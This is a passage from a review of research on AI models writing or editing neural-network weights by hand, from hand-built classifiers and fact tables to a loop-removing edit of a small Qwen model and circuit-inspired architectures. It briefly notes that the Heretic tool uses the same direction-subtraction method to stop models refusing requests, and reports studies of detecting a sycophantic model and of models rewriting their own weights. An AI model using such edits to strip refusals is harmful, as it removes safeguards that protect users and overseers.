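The written networks did better than guessing on the first six tasks, but 256 labelled images were enough for trained networks to beat them on all six, though only barely on the 14 chest findings. On the uterus task, the trained network was almost perfect with just 117 training images. Both writers' networks beat MedSigLIP on five tasks. This result is weaker than it sounds because MedSigLIP was given enlarged versions of tiny images and scored far worse than guessing on pneumonia.

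Astra's result on the uterus task shows what can go wrong without data. The task was to tell whether the uterus bends forwards or backwards. Astra applied the definition literally and designed networks that compared the upper part of the image with the lower part, on the assumption that the cervical canal would be there. The images did not have that layout, so the networks usually gave the wrong answer. Reversing their answers would have raised the AUC from 0.136 to 0.864, above Opus's score. Astra had no labelled images, and a handful would have revealed the mistake.

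Opus wrote that about 73 per cent of the breast images show no cancer. The true share is 73.1 per cent, and the figure was not in the prompt, which suggests that the models had learned about these public datasets in training. Such information affects the bias, which doesn't change the AUC when there are only two possible answers. Lindholz and colleagues included the uterus images because they had been public only since February 2026 and few people had downloaded them. Both models set the bias to zero there, which fits the idea that they had no such information about those images.

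A hand-written network does have a safety advantage. Networks trained on X-rays sometimes learn to recognise the hospital or the scanner instead of the disease, because one hospital may have more sick patients than another. A network written from textbook knowledge can't pick up such a shortcut from the images. A radiologist can also check the stated reason for each weight, though the reasons may still be wrong, as Astra's were.

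### From pixels to words

Ordinary photographs are harder still. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Hyunjong Ok and Jaeho Lee had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Across eight architectures, the networks recognised only 21 to 28 per cent of the photographs, while guessing would get 10 per cent. People can draw the shapes of the curve and edge detectors described above, but a single pixel has no meaning that a writer could use to choose its weight.

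The result was very different when a trained vision model, DINOv2, first translated each photograph into a set of codes. Claude looked at five example images for each code, named the objects in them and counted how often each kind appeared. A table built from these counts recognised 96.1 per cent of the photographs. But gradient descent did about as well with the same codes and only 100 labelled images, so the accuracy came mostly from DINOv2. The last step of a classifier is easy to write by hand once a trained network has turned pixels into meaningful units.

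Ok and Lee's main test used ARC, a set of four-choice school science questions. They gave three language models a place to run code and only ten ARC questions as examples. In some runs, the language model wrote weights for an existing architecture, and in others it could design the whole network. When they could design the network, none of the three models built a transformer. They all wrote facts in plain English and compiled them into a table with one fact per row.

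### How the fact table answers a question

The first table by Claude Opus 5.5 has 4,288 facts. It groups 361,150 words into 3,368 concepts, so that "larger", "bigger" and "big", for example, all count as the same thing. Each row is a list with one number per concept, and nearly all the numbers are zero, since a typical fact involves about seven concepts. The question and each possible answer become similar lists. Leaving out some smaller corrections, the score of answer c is

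score(c) = the largest value, over all facts i, of (kᵢ · q) × (kᵢ · o꜀)

where kᵢ is the list for fact i, q is the list for the question and o꜀ contains the concepts in the answer that are not already in the question. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, so it measures how much two lists have in common. Multiplying the two overlaps ensures that a fact counts only if it has something to do with both the question and the answer.

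One test question asks which adaptation helps a bird fly. The possible answers are larger feet, bigger eyes, longer beaks and hollow bones. Claude's table includes the fact that hollow bones make birds light so they can fly. Suppose it also had two simpler facts about birds and that every concept counted equally:

| Fact | Shared with the question | Shared with an answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
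| Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly | bird, fly | hollow, bones | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Birds eat with their beaks | bird | beak | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Many birds fly south in winter | bird, fly | nothing | 2 × 0 = 0 |

Hollow bones therefore has the highest score. The real network gives rarer concepts more weight, so its scores are different, but it also picks hollow bones. The best fact for hollow bones scores 70, while the best facts for the other answers score between 13 and 22. The full network also adds small contributions from other facts, has rules for words like "not", and does a second search using concepts from the best facts.

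Claude then improved its table over five generations. In each generation it made two attempts, and the one that did better on a separate set of questions became the starting point for the next. The table compares the result with other networks on 3,530 test questions.

| Network | Weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing architecture trained from scratch | 129 million | 24.6% |
| Best small network trained from scratch | 3.3 million | 32.7% |
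| Small transformer, weights written by Claude | up to 4 million | 36.1% |
| Existing architectures, weights written by Claude (average of 15) | 129 million to 2.6 billion | 43.1% |
| Claude's own design, first generation | 0.9 million | 50.8% |
| Claude's own design, fifth generation | 3.4 million | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained and then trained on ARC | 752 million | 82.1% |

Guessing gives 25 per cent. The networks in the first two rows learned from 3,358 ARC questions, starting from random weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, had already been trained on a large amount of text before it saw the same questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also did better with tables than with the architectures they were given, but their best tables reached only about 47 per cent.

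### Why a table suits a writer

A writer who can't use gradients has to find mistakes by reasoning. Claude wrote practice questions, ran its network on them, looked at the wrong answers, and added or changed a line. This works best if a wrong answer can be traced to a particular line and changing that line doesn't affect the rest of the network.

Ok and Lee tested whether the tables have these properties. When Claude's first table could use only the best fact for each answer, it got 49.1 per cent right, compared with 50.8 per cent for the full version. Most answers therefore depend on one sentence that a person can read. Ok and Lee also deleted one line at a time and counted how many of the 3,530 answers changed. In two of Claude's tables, deleting a line changed fewer than one answer on average.

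Changes to written transformers spread further. Deleting a line from one of Claude's transformers changed 4.8 answers on average, and in another it changed 1,351. The larger number came from an avoidable flaw in Claude's program for the second transformer, which took the codes for all the words from a single sequence of random numbers, so removing a line shifted nearly every code after it.

A more basic problem is that facts in a transformer share limited space. On a related task, one of Claude's transformers had to store about 2,800 possible answer words as lists of 58 numbers. At most 58 such lists can be completely independent, so looking up one word also partly retrieves others. On Claude's practice questions, the same scoring rule got 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 without this interference and about 0.24 with it. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and can learn to limit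 the interference, but someone adding one fact at a time can't easily do the same.

The facts themselves account for much of the tables' success. Ok and Lee ran BM25, a standard keyword search, on the text that Claude had written for each network. With the text for the fifth-generation tables, the search alone answered 48.4 per cent of the questions correctly, about 6 points fewer than the tables. With the text for the small transformers, which contained similar facts, the search scored 8 points higher than the networks, so compiling the facts into a transformer lost some of their value.

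It is also uncertain whether the writers chose tables because tables are easier to edit. Searching a list of facts is a well-known approach to ARC, and one model's explanation of its choice included this. When Ok and Lee forbade Claude to store facts as rows, it built a different kind of memory that had over 100 times as many nonzero values and scored about 5 points lower.

The tables were also slow. They compare every question with every fact, and on a graphics processor the fifth-generation table took 90 times as long as a transformer of the same size. Ok and Lee therefore designed a structure of their own for Claude to fill in. It picks the 16 most important concepts in a question, which form 120 pairs, and calculates where to look for each pair:

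row = remainder of (a × p + b) ÷ H

Here a and b are the numbers of the two concepts, p is a fixed prime number and H is the number of rows. With p = 7 and 20 rows, for example, concepts 3 and 5 lead to row 6, because 3 × 7 + 5 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 20. In the bird question, the pair "adaptation" and "fly" leads to a row that contains "hollow" and "bones". The network reads 120 rows however many facts the table holds. After five generations it answered 52.4 per cent of the questions correctly, 2 percentage points below Claude's design, and was 17 times as fast as a transformer of the same size. People who understood why the tables were slow could design a faster structure, much as Nasu had designed a fast evaluation network for shogi.

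### Where the knowledge came from

The two networks had access to different knowledge, so the scores of 54.4 and 32.7 per cent do not show that writing weights works better than gradient descent. The trained network had only 3,358 questions to learn from. If none of them mentioned that birds have hollow bones, it could not learn that. Claude had already learned about birds, and nearly everything else in a school science course, by gradient descent on an enormous amount of text.

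Qwen3.5-0.8B is a fairer comparison in this respect, since it also learned from a large amount of text. It did far better than any written table, but it has more than 200 times as many weights as Claude's best table. Pretraining does not guarantee success. Another pretrained language model, gemma-3-270m-it, has 268 million weights but reached only 39.2 per cent after training on the same questions.

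None of these comparisons keeps both knowledge and size the same. A better test would train a small network on Claude's facts and practice questions. If the network matched the table, the advantage would come from what Claude knows. If it did much worse, writing the weights directly would itself help, at least for storing facts in a small space.

Copying from the test seems to be a smaller problem. Claude might have remembered ARC questions from its training, but its facts overlapped with the test questions about as often as with similar questions it had never seen. Removing the overlapping lines hardly changed the scores.

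The tables also contain only what the writer thought to include. Claude's fifth-generation table got 50.1 per cent on SciQ, another set of science questions at a similar level, but did no better than guessing on MMLU, which covers many subjects at a higher level. Within ARC, it answered 62.6 per cent of the easy questions and 37.8 per cent of the hard ones. The tables can find a relevant fact, but they can't chain several facts together to reach an answer.

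Written weights may still be useful when labelled data is scarce. Ok and Lee also had Claude write networks that sort news articles by topic. Without any training data, these sorted about 84 per cent of articles correctly, and networks trained from random weights needed thousands of labelled articles to do as well. When trained on 100 labelled articles, networks that started from random weights reached at most 63.6 per cent accuracy, while those that started from Claude's weights reached up to 84.7 per cent. Further training had ruined Lehmann's game-playing networks, but it barely changed the accuracy of Claude's news networks.

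## Repairing a trained language model by editing its weights

An engineer who can't write a whole language model by hand may still be able to find and fix one fault in a trained one by changing a small share of its weights. In the best-known attempt, Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra edit a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edited model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

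### A model that rarely finished its answers

Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 0.8 billion weights. It can answer directly or use a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning first. In thinking mode it often falls into a loop, repeating the same few lines until it reaches the maximum length for an answer. Its developers warn about these loops in the documentation.

The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. In thinking mode, 93 per cent of the model's answers hit the limit. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without using gradients. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt mentioned loops as a possible problem but not how to fix them.

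Astra could analyse and change the weights with Python code. It could also run the model up to 50 times (forward passes), each time on a batch of practice problems or other texts. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the work took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage.

### Subtracting a direction

Each layer of this model adds its output to the residual stream, a list of 1,024 numbers at each position in the text. A direction is a way of changing all these numbers together in fixed proportions.

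*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how Astra found a direction associated with loops. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model, averaged the residual stream separately over the looping and productive texts, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.

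Astra then looked for weights that write this direction. An MLP layer ends in a table of weights with one column for each of its 3,584 neurons. When a neuron is active, the layer adds that neuron's column to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. If a column w points partly along u, the neuron pushes the model towards looping. The size of this push is u · w, the sum of the products of matching entries. Astra changed columns by the formula

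new w = w − α × (u · w) × u

where α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1). Then u · w = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 1, the formula subtracts 2 × u = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). This new column is at right angles to u, so the neuron no longer pushes towards looping, but the rest of what it writes is unchanged. With α = 6, the formula subtracts (7.2, 9.6) and leaves (−5.2, −8.6), whose dot product with u is −10. The neuron now pushes away from looping five times as hard as it originally pushed towards it.

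Astra tried several versions on practice problems from two mathematics datasets:

| Columns changed in layers 15 and 19 | Strength α | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | about 9% |
| all | 1 | 33% |
| all | 2 | 43% |
| all | 3 | 48% |
| 64 per layer | 6 | 55% |

When Astra used a random direction instead of u, the model solved only 12.5 per cent, so the gain didn't come from just disturbing the two layers. Astra kept the last version, which edits the 64 columns in each layer that added the most of u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changes 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

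### How much the edit helped

After the edit, 33.1 per cent of MATH-500 answers reached the limit. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent, although Astra had developed the edit using mathematics problems.

Takehi and colleagues also ran the experiment with smaller budgets. Maier and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) give the results:

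| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The mathematics score rose sharply only in the run that stopped most of the loops. The IFEval score was lower with 25 passes than with 10. With only one run per budget, we can't separate the effect of the budget from chance.

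Later work gives some idea of the luck involved. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 50 passes in three new attempts to improve the same model's mathematics. The edits raised MATH-500 accuracy by 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. The most successful changed 1,023 weights, while the least successful changed over a million. All three edits were in the model's last layer, whereas the original was in layers 15 and 19, so the original edit was one of several ways to improve the score.

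### The same model with thinking mode off

The sixfold improvement depends heavily on how people run the model. Qwen3.5-0.8B has thinking mode off by default. Novaknown describes a test in which a user ran the unedited model with the developers' recommended settings for this mode and the same token limit. The model scored 44.0 to 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, depending on how the user counted answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit. Changing the settings therefore helped about as much as editing the weights.

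In a separate replication by Jonathan Coletti, the edit lowered the model's score from 45.8 to 43.6 per cent with thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, the edited model scored 50.2 per cent.

Takehi and colleagues reply that they chose a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that switching thinking mode off doesn't fix the weights. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of repair, but the size of the gain mostly reflects how badly the model was failing before the edit. The model's developers also recommend sampling more randomly in thinking mode and allowing up to 81,920 tokens for competition problems, so the original test didn't use the recommended settings for that mode either.

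### Cheaper ways to stop the loops

Barry noticed that Astra had found the loop direction in 15 minutes and then spent about eight hours choosing which columns to change and by how much. The second task is close to a linear program, a standard type of problem that involves minimising a quantity subject to limits on weighted sums.

Barry collected the activity of the neurons at tokens deep inside loops and at tokens well before any loop began. The program then solved for one number per column so that the edit pushed strongly away from u at the looping tokens and hardly at all at the pre-loop tokens. It also kept the total size of these numbers small, which tends to make most of them exactly zero. No solution met every requirement, so the program allowed violations but penalized them. Barry kept eight columns per layer and solved the problem again using only those. Each solution took about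 a minute.

| Version | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, Barry's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The linear program matched Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights. (Astra's count is slightly below 131,072 because rounding erased some of its changes.) For the last row, Barry found the direction with a simple detector of repeated text instead of Astra's examples. Both programs still used the two layers Astra had chosen.

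Barry also found that a steering vector has the same effect. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing any weights. Wang and colleagues show that Astra's edit is a form of steering whose strength depends on what the model is currently computing. They credit Astra for building the steering direction from short invented texts, which worked substantially better than building it from the model's real answers.

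Syed (2026) provided the missing comparison with gradient descent in *A Bias in Disguise*. The model solved practice problems with thinking mode off and was then trained to give its own correct answers with thinking mode on. Training could change only the weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4 to 39.0 per cent. When training could change 1,398 weights, 50 examples and about two minutes on one graphics processor were enough to reach about 40 per cent.

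Astra's edit changed a tiny share of the model, which is less impressive than it sounds because small edits can work even when the weights are chosen at random. When Syed trained 139,750 weights in random positions, the model scored 43.4 per cent, about as well as with carefully chosen weights. With only 1,398 weights, random positions hardly helped, so the choice of weights does matter for much smaller edits.

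In Syed's test, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent under the original limit of 32,768 tokens, while the best gradient edit at full strength scored 45.7 per cent. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7 per cent and the 1,398-weight gradient edit scored 39.5 per cent. Astra's edit still let the model reason at great length, while the gradient edits made it finish early.

Combining the two edits worked better than using either alone. When Syed added a gradient edit at half strength to Astra's edit, the model scored 62.2 per cent on MATH-500 and used about half as many tokens as with Astra's edit alone. This score may be slightly too high because Syed chose the strength from three options by their MATH-500 scores. The quarter-strength version also beat Astra's edit by almost 8 points.

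### Whether a person could have done it

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher could and would have fixed the model the same way. The researcher would write some looping and non-looping texts, compare the residual streams, find the weights that contribute most to the difference, and try reducing them. The tool Heretic already uses much the same method to stop models from refusing requests. Goedecke wrongly says the loops started after 32,000 tokens, when they filled answers up to that limit, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

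Goedecke compares editing weights to editing a compiled program, which is possible but usually worse than changing the source code and recompiling. The equivalent for a language model is further training. Honnibal also thinks Astra did what a human engineer could do, but notes that AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed.

Astra relied on running the model as well as reading its weights. In another experiment by Takehi and colleagues, it had to identify which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. According to Maier, it failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. When it could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right in all three attempts, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

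These objections weaken the claim that Astra has superhuman insight into weights. They matter less to the question of whether understanding a network helps improve it, because a person who followed Goedecke's steps would also be using knowledge of what the network computes.

### Removing an obstacle

The edit removed an obstacle left by training but added no new mathematical ability. Takehi and colleagues say it let the model finish answers it could already work out. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

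Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One of their mathematics edits raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on SciBench, a set of science problems, by 20 points, while an edit made for SciBench raised it by 17, as one would expect if the same fault limited the model in both mathematics and science. The larger Qwen3.5-9B already scored 97.7 per cent on MATH-500, and Astra found no edit that raised that score. Astra kept the original weights in 6 of the 16 runs across all tasks and both models.

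Syed suggests that Astra's edit may also improve the reasoning itself. With that edit, 76.8 per cent of finished answers were correct, compared with 52.2 per cent with the 1,398-weight gradient edit. But the model finished only 68 per cent of its answers with Astra's edit, compared with 88 per cent with the gradient edit. The unfinished problems were probably harder on average, so leaving them out would make Astra's edit look better.

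A larger model can make a similar repair to itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to graded answers. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, and fewer of its answers were cut off at the token limit. In five of eight sessions, it withdrew its edit. Smaller models in the same family did worse, and one with 9 billion weights reduced its own accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

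Edits can also make existing abilities easier to use. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had language models edit a small Qwen model so that it could do tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt. The editors usually measured how 16 examples changed the residual stream, then wrote that change into the weights. The finished edits worked about as well as giving the model examples or training it by gradient descent. But when the prompt was reworded, accuracy with one editor's changes fell to 13 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the unedited model with examples.

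Skianis and Likas gave Gemini 4 Argon descriptions of two simple arithmetic tasks, doubling a number and adding seven, but no answers. Gemini edited a trained language model's weights to build circuits that worked on digits. With these circuits, the model got every unseen number right, whereas the original model with 16 examples was right 81 to 84 per cent of the time. Each circuit changed about ten million weights, and the edits damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Its perplexity rose to 34 after one edit and to 752,686 after the other, which left it unable to predict text at all.

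## Architectures inspired by circuits found in transformers

Designers who know which circuits transformers tend to learn can change the architecture so that those circuits form earlier in training or need fewer parts. Gradient descent still sets all the weights, so this is probably the easiest way to use knowledge of a network's internals to build a better one. Some of the largest tests of whether such knowledge helps also come from this approach, on models with billions of weights.

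### The induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit, called an induction head, that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in transformers of many sizes. The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. If a text so far reads "Mr Potts saw Mr", the circuit makes "Potts" more likely as the next token. This works even for a name that never appeared in the training data, because the circuit copies from the text itself.

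The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. The first copies each token into the position after it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | Potts | saw | Mr |
| Added by the first head | – | previous token: Mr | previous token: Potts | previous token: saw |

The second head is in a later layer. At position 4, where the current token is "Mr", it searches for a position whose previous token was "Mr". It finds position 2 and copies the token there, "Potts".

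One layer is normally not enough, because a head weights each position by comparing only its contents with those of the current position. Before the first head has run, position 2 contains "Potts" and nothing that connects it with "Mr". Position 1 contains "Mr" and so matches, but it can't contain "Potts", because each position receives information only from itself and earlier ones.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at many points during training. In those with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, these models became much better at using earlier text, an abrupt improvement that never occurred in one-layer models. Before the change, perplexity was less than 14 per cent lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Afterwards, it was about a third lower.

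To test whether the circuit was responsible, the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Attention compares the current position with a list of numbers at each earlier position, called its key. They mixed each key with the one before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested a transformer in which each attention head mixes a token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion set by training. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In small models without MLP layers, disabling these heads removed almost all of the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads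 account for most of this ability is only correlational.

The researchers mixed the keys to test a hypothesis, not to build a better model. Still, one extra weight per head gave a one-layer transformer an ability it otherwise never learned.

### A layer built to pass recall tests

Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts because it compares every position with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size memory, which they update with each new token. Early versions were much worse than transformers at predicting text.

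Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to do such tasks accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its input. In the induction task, a model has to repeat the token that followed a special marker earlier in the input. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer 2. The table shows how often two-layer models were right.

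| Layer | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (older state space layer) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| GSS (older state space layer) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (new layer) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older layers were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both:

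output = q × memory(delay(k) × v)

Here k, v and q are three signals that the layer computes from each token, "delay" provides recent values of k, and "memory" stores its input for the rest of the text. Suppose one part of the layer handles the key "a", with k and q equal to 1 when the token is "a" and 0 otherwise. When the 2 arrives, the delayed k is 1 because the previous token was "a", so 1 × 2 = 2 goes into memory. When the 4 arrives, the delayed k is 0 because the previous token was "c", so nothing is added. When "a" appears again, q is 1 and the layer outputs the stored 2. The delay does the same job as the first head of the induction circuit.

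The researchers then trained language models with 12 layers and about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of web text. Some of these models kept ordinary attention in two layers. An ordinary transformer reached a perplexity of 20.6.

| Main layer | No attention | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 was 3 points better than GSS and almost as good as the transformer. Fu and colleagues put more emphasis on a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers, which beat the transformer by 1 point. But a hybrid with the older GSS layer beat the transformer by 0.8, so using H3 instead of GSS added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The two attention layers did nearly everything that H3 was designed to do. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of that size.

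### Where cheaper layers fall short

A year later, researchers from the same Stanford group found that the test H3 had passed was too easy. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights (*Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023). The models without attention had perplexities up to 2.1 points higher than comparable transformers.

To find where the gap came from, they picked out tokens that a model could predict by recall. These tokens completed a pair that had already appeared in the same text but was fairly rare in the training data, such as the second "Rice" in a text that mentions Tim Rice twice. They made up only 6.4 per cent of tokens but accounted for 82 per cent of the gap between attention and the more efficient models on average. The share ranged from about 40 per cent for a very simple design to 100 per cent for some of the best. On the recall tokens, a transformer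 with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41, while Hyena, a successor to H3, had 3.43 with 20 times as many weights as the transformer.

H3's recall test had one query per text, always at the end, and used very few different symbols. Ordinary text requires many recalls over varying distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The layers that use less compute than attention combine earlier positions with weights that are the same for every text, so they handle some distances well and others badly. Attention instead uses the text itself to determine which positions matter. Arora and colleagues proved that the lower-compute layers they studied must get wider as texts get longer to solve a more realistic recall task, whereas attention doesn't.

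Based on this analysis, the researchers added attention only where a pair of tokens repeated. Their best hybrids closed 97.4 per cent of the gap while avoiding most of the computation that attention requires on long texts.

It is less clear how much of this success is due to interpretability. Arora and colleagues found the weakness by sorting a model's errors, which doesn't require looking at its weights. The work on induction heads gave people a strong reason to think recall mattered in language models, but it was not the only source of the idea, as research on associative recall goes back to 1969.

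### Hybrids with billions of weights

The weakness persists in much larger models. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares transformers with three kinds of attention-free models. The models have 1.3 to 8 billion weights and were trained on at least a trillion tokens. In one test, a model reads sentences giving the birth years of five people, scattered through unrelated text, and must give the first person's year. Every model was right at least 99 per cent of the time when there was no unrelated text. With 2,000 unrelated tokens, the transformers with 8 billion weights were right more than 97 per cent of the time, but the best attention-free model was right 68.2 per cent of the time.

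The same attention-free models matched or beat the ordinary transformers on a standard set of 13 tests, which mostly measure knowledge stored in the weights. Their memory could also hold far more than five names and years. Allen-Zhu therefore thinks the models could represent a solution but were slow to learn one, because they have to learn what to keep before they see the question.

Several companies now combine the two kinds of layer. Falcon-H1, with up to 34 billion weights, and Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion, were both released in 2025 and keep some full attention. According to Allen-Zhu, people usually explain hybrids as a compromise between the quality of attention and the speed of layers that need less compute. Developers could find that compromise by trying different mixtures, without knowing about any circuit. Allen-Zhu suspects that recall is the real reason these models still need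 attention.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used circuit findings, but without success. Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the company's earlier hybrid looked as good as a transformer on the popular tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combined several pieces of information. MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer for M2, a model with about 230 billion weights.

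The company had also tried to convert a trained model by restricting some of its attention to nearby tokens, but the results got worse as texts got longer. Sun's team found that induction heads and other heads that retrieve information form early, and that further training hardly changes them. Leaving full attention in those heads would have reduced the damage, but the team couldn't find them all. LMSYS (2025) calls the return to full attention a pragmatic choice and expects more efficient attention to become worthwhile as texts get longer. MiniMax seems to agree, since VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes another attempt to avoid computing full attention.

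### Direct access to neighbouring tokens

In an induction circuit, the first head only passes each token to the next position. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, compares using attention for this to shooting a bird with a cannon, because attention searches the whole text to find something one step away. Canon layers provide a direct route:

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

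Here hₜ is one of the numbers at position t, and training sets a separate group of four weights for each number in the list. If w₁ is 0.5 and the others are 0, position 2 in the earlier example receives half of what is at position 1, so it contains information about both "Mr" and "Potts" before any attention head has run. Liu's 181-weight adder combined neighbouring digits in much the same way.

Allen-Zhu tested this on copying a sequence of 500 tokens. A one-layer transformer needed at least 128 numbers at each position. With Canon layers, 16 were enough, as they were for an ordinary two-layer transformer. In larger models, Canon layers are placed at up to four points in every layer.

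The table compares ordinary Llama-style transformers with versions with added Canon layers, all trained on a trillion tokens. The last column shows how much less training data the Canon version needed to reach the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a test covering many subjects.

| Weights | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | Training data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
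| 3 billion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The baselines are strong. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate for both versions, and the ordinary 8-billion-weight model scored 2.5 points higher on ten of these tests than a similar model that Nvidia trained on the same data. Canon layers add at most 0.15 per cent to the number of weights, and an optimised version adds 2 to 3 per cent to the time per training step. At every size, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the 13-test average.

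However, the Canon models also used a different position encoding, applying the standard one to only a quarter of the dimensions in each head. The gains can therefore only be attributed to the two changes together. An earlier comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, found no clear gain on standard tests, so small experiments can fail to show that a design is useful.

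Canon layers follow the same logic as the induction circuit, but the idea came from experiments. Allen-Zhu traces it to an earlier study of artificial languages, in which simply averaging the last few tokens worked surprisingly well. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights improved results on small artificial tasks. The induction circuit helps explain why such a crude operation is useful.

The short convolution, a weighted sum over the last few tokens, does trace back to induction heads. It developed from the delay that Fu and colleagues included in H3 to pass an induction test. Later attention-free designs such as Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet adopted it, and it is now part of large commercial models, since Falcon-H1 uses Mamba2 and Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet.

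The short convolution also seems to be an important component. In Allen-Zhu's small artificial tasks, removing it from Mamba2 reduced performance to the level of a much simpler design. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet, which has an elaborate rule for correcting its memory, beat that simpler design at every size up to 8 billion weights. Once both had Canon layers, they scored within 0.3 points of each other on the 13-test average. Much of the elaborate rule's advantage apparently came from giving the model easier access to the last few tokens.

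But engineers might well have found the short convolution without any knowledge of circuits. Primer, a transformer variant from 2021, has one in its attention layers. Its designers found it with an automated search over architectures, before Olsson and colleagues published their paper. Allen-Zhu learned of Primer only after releasing the first version of the Canon work.

Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, use a similar trick. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a change that adds part of each token's representation, about 7 per cent on average, to the next token's. A later change shifts some of the keys by one position, explicitly to make induction possible in a single layer. This closely resembles the mixed keys that Olsson and colleagues used as a test.

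### A gate for heads with nothing to do

The factors that a standard attention head assigns to earlier positions must add up to 1, a constraint that the 36-weight adder had to avoid. A head with nothing useful to contribute therefore can't set them all to zero, and trained models often put them on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink.

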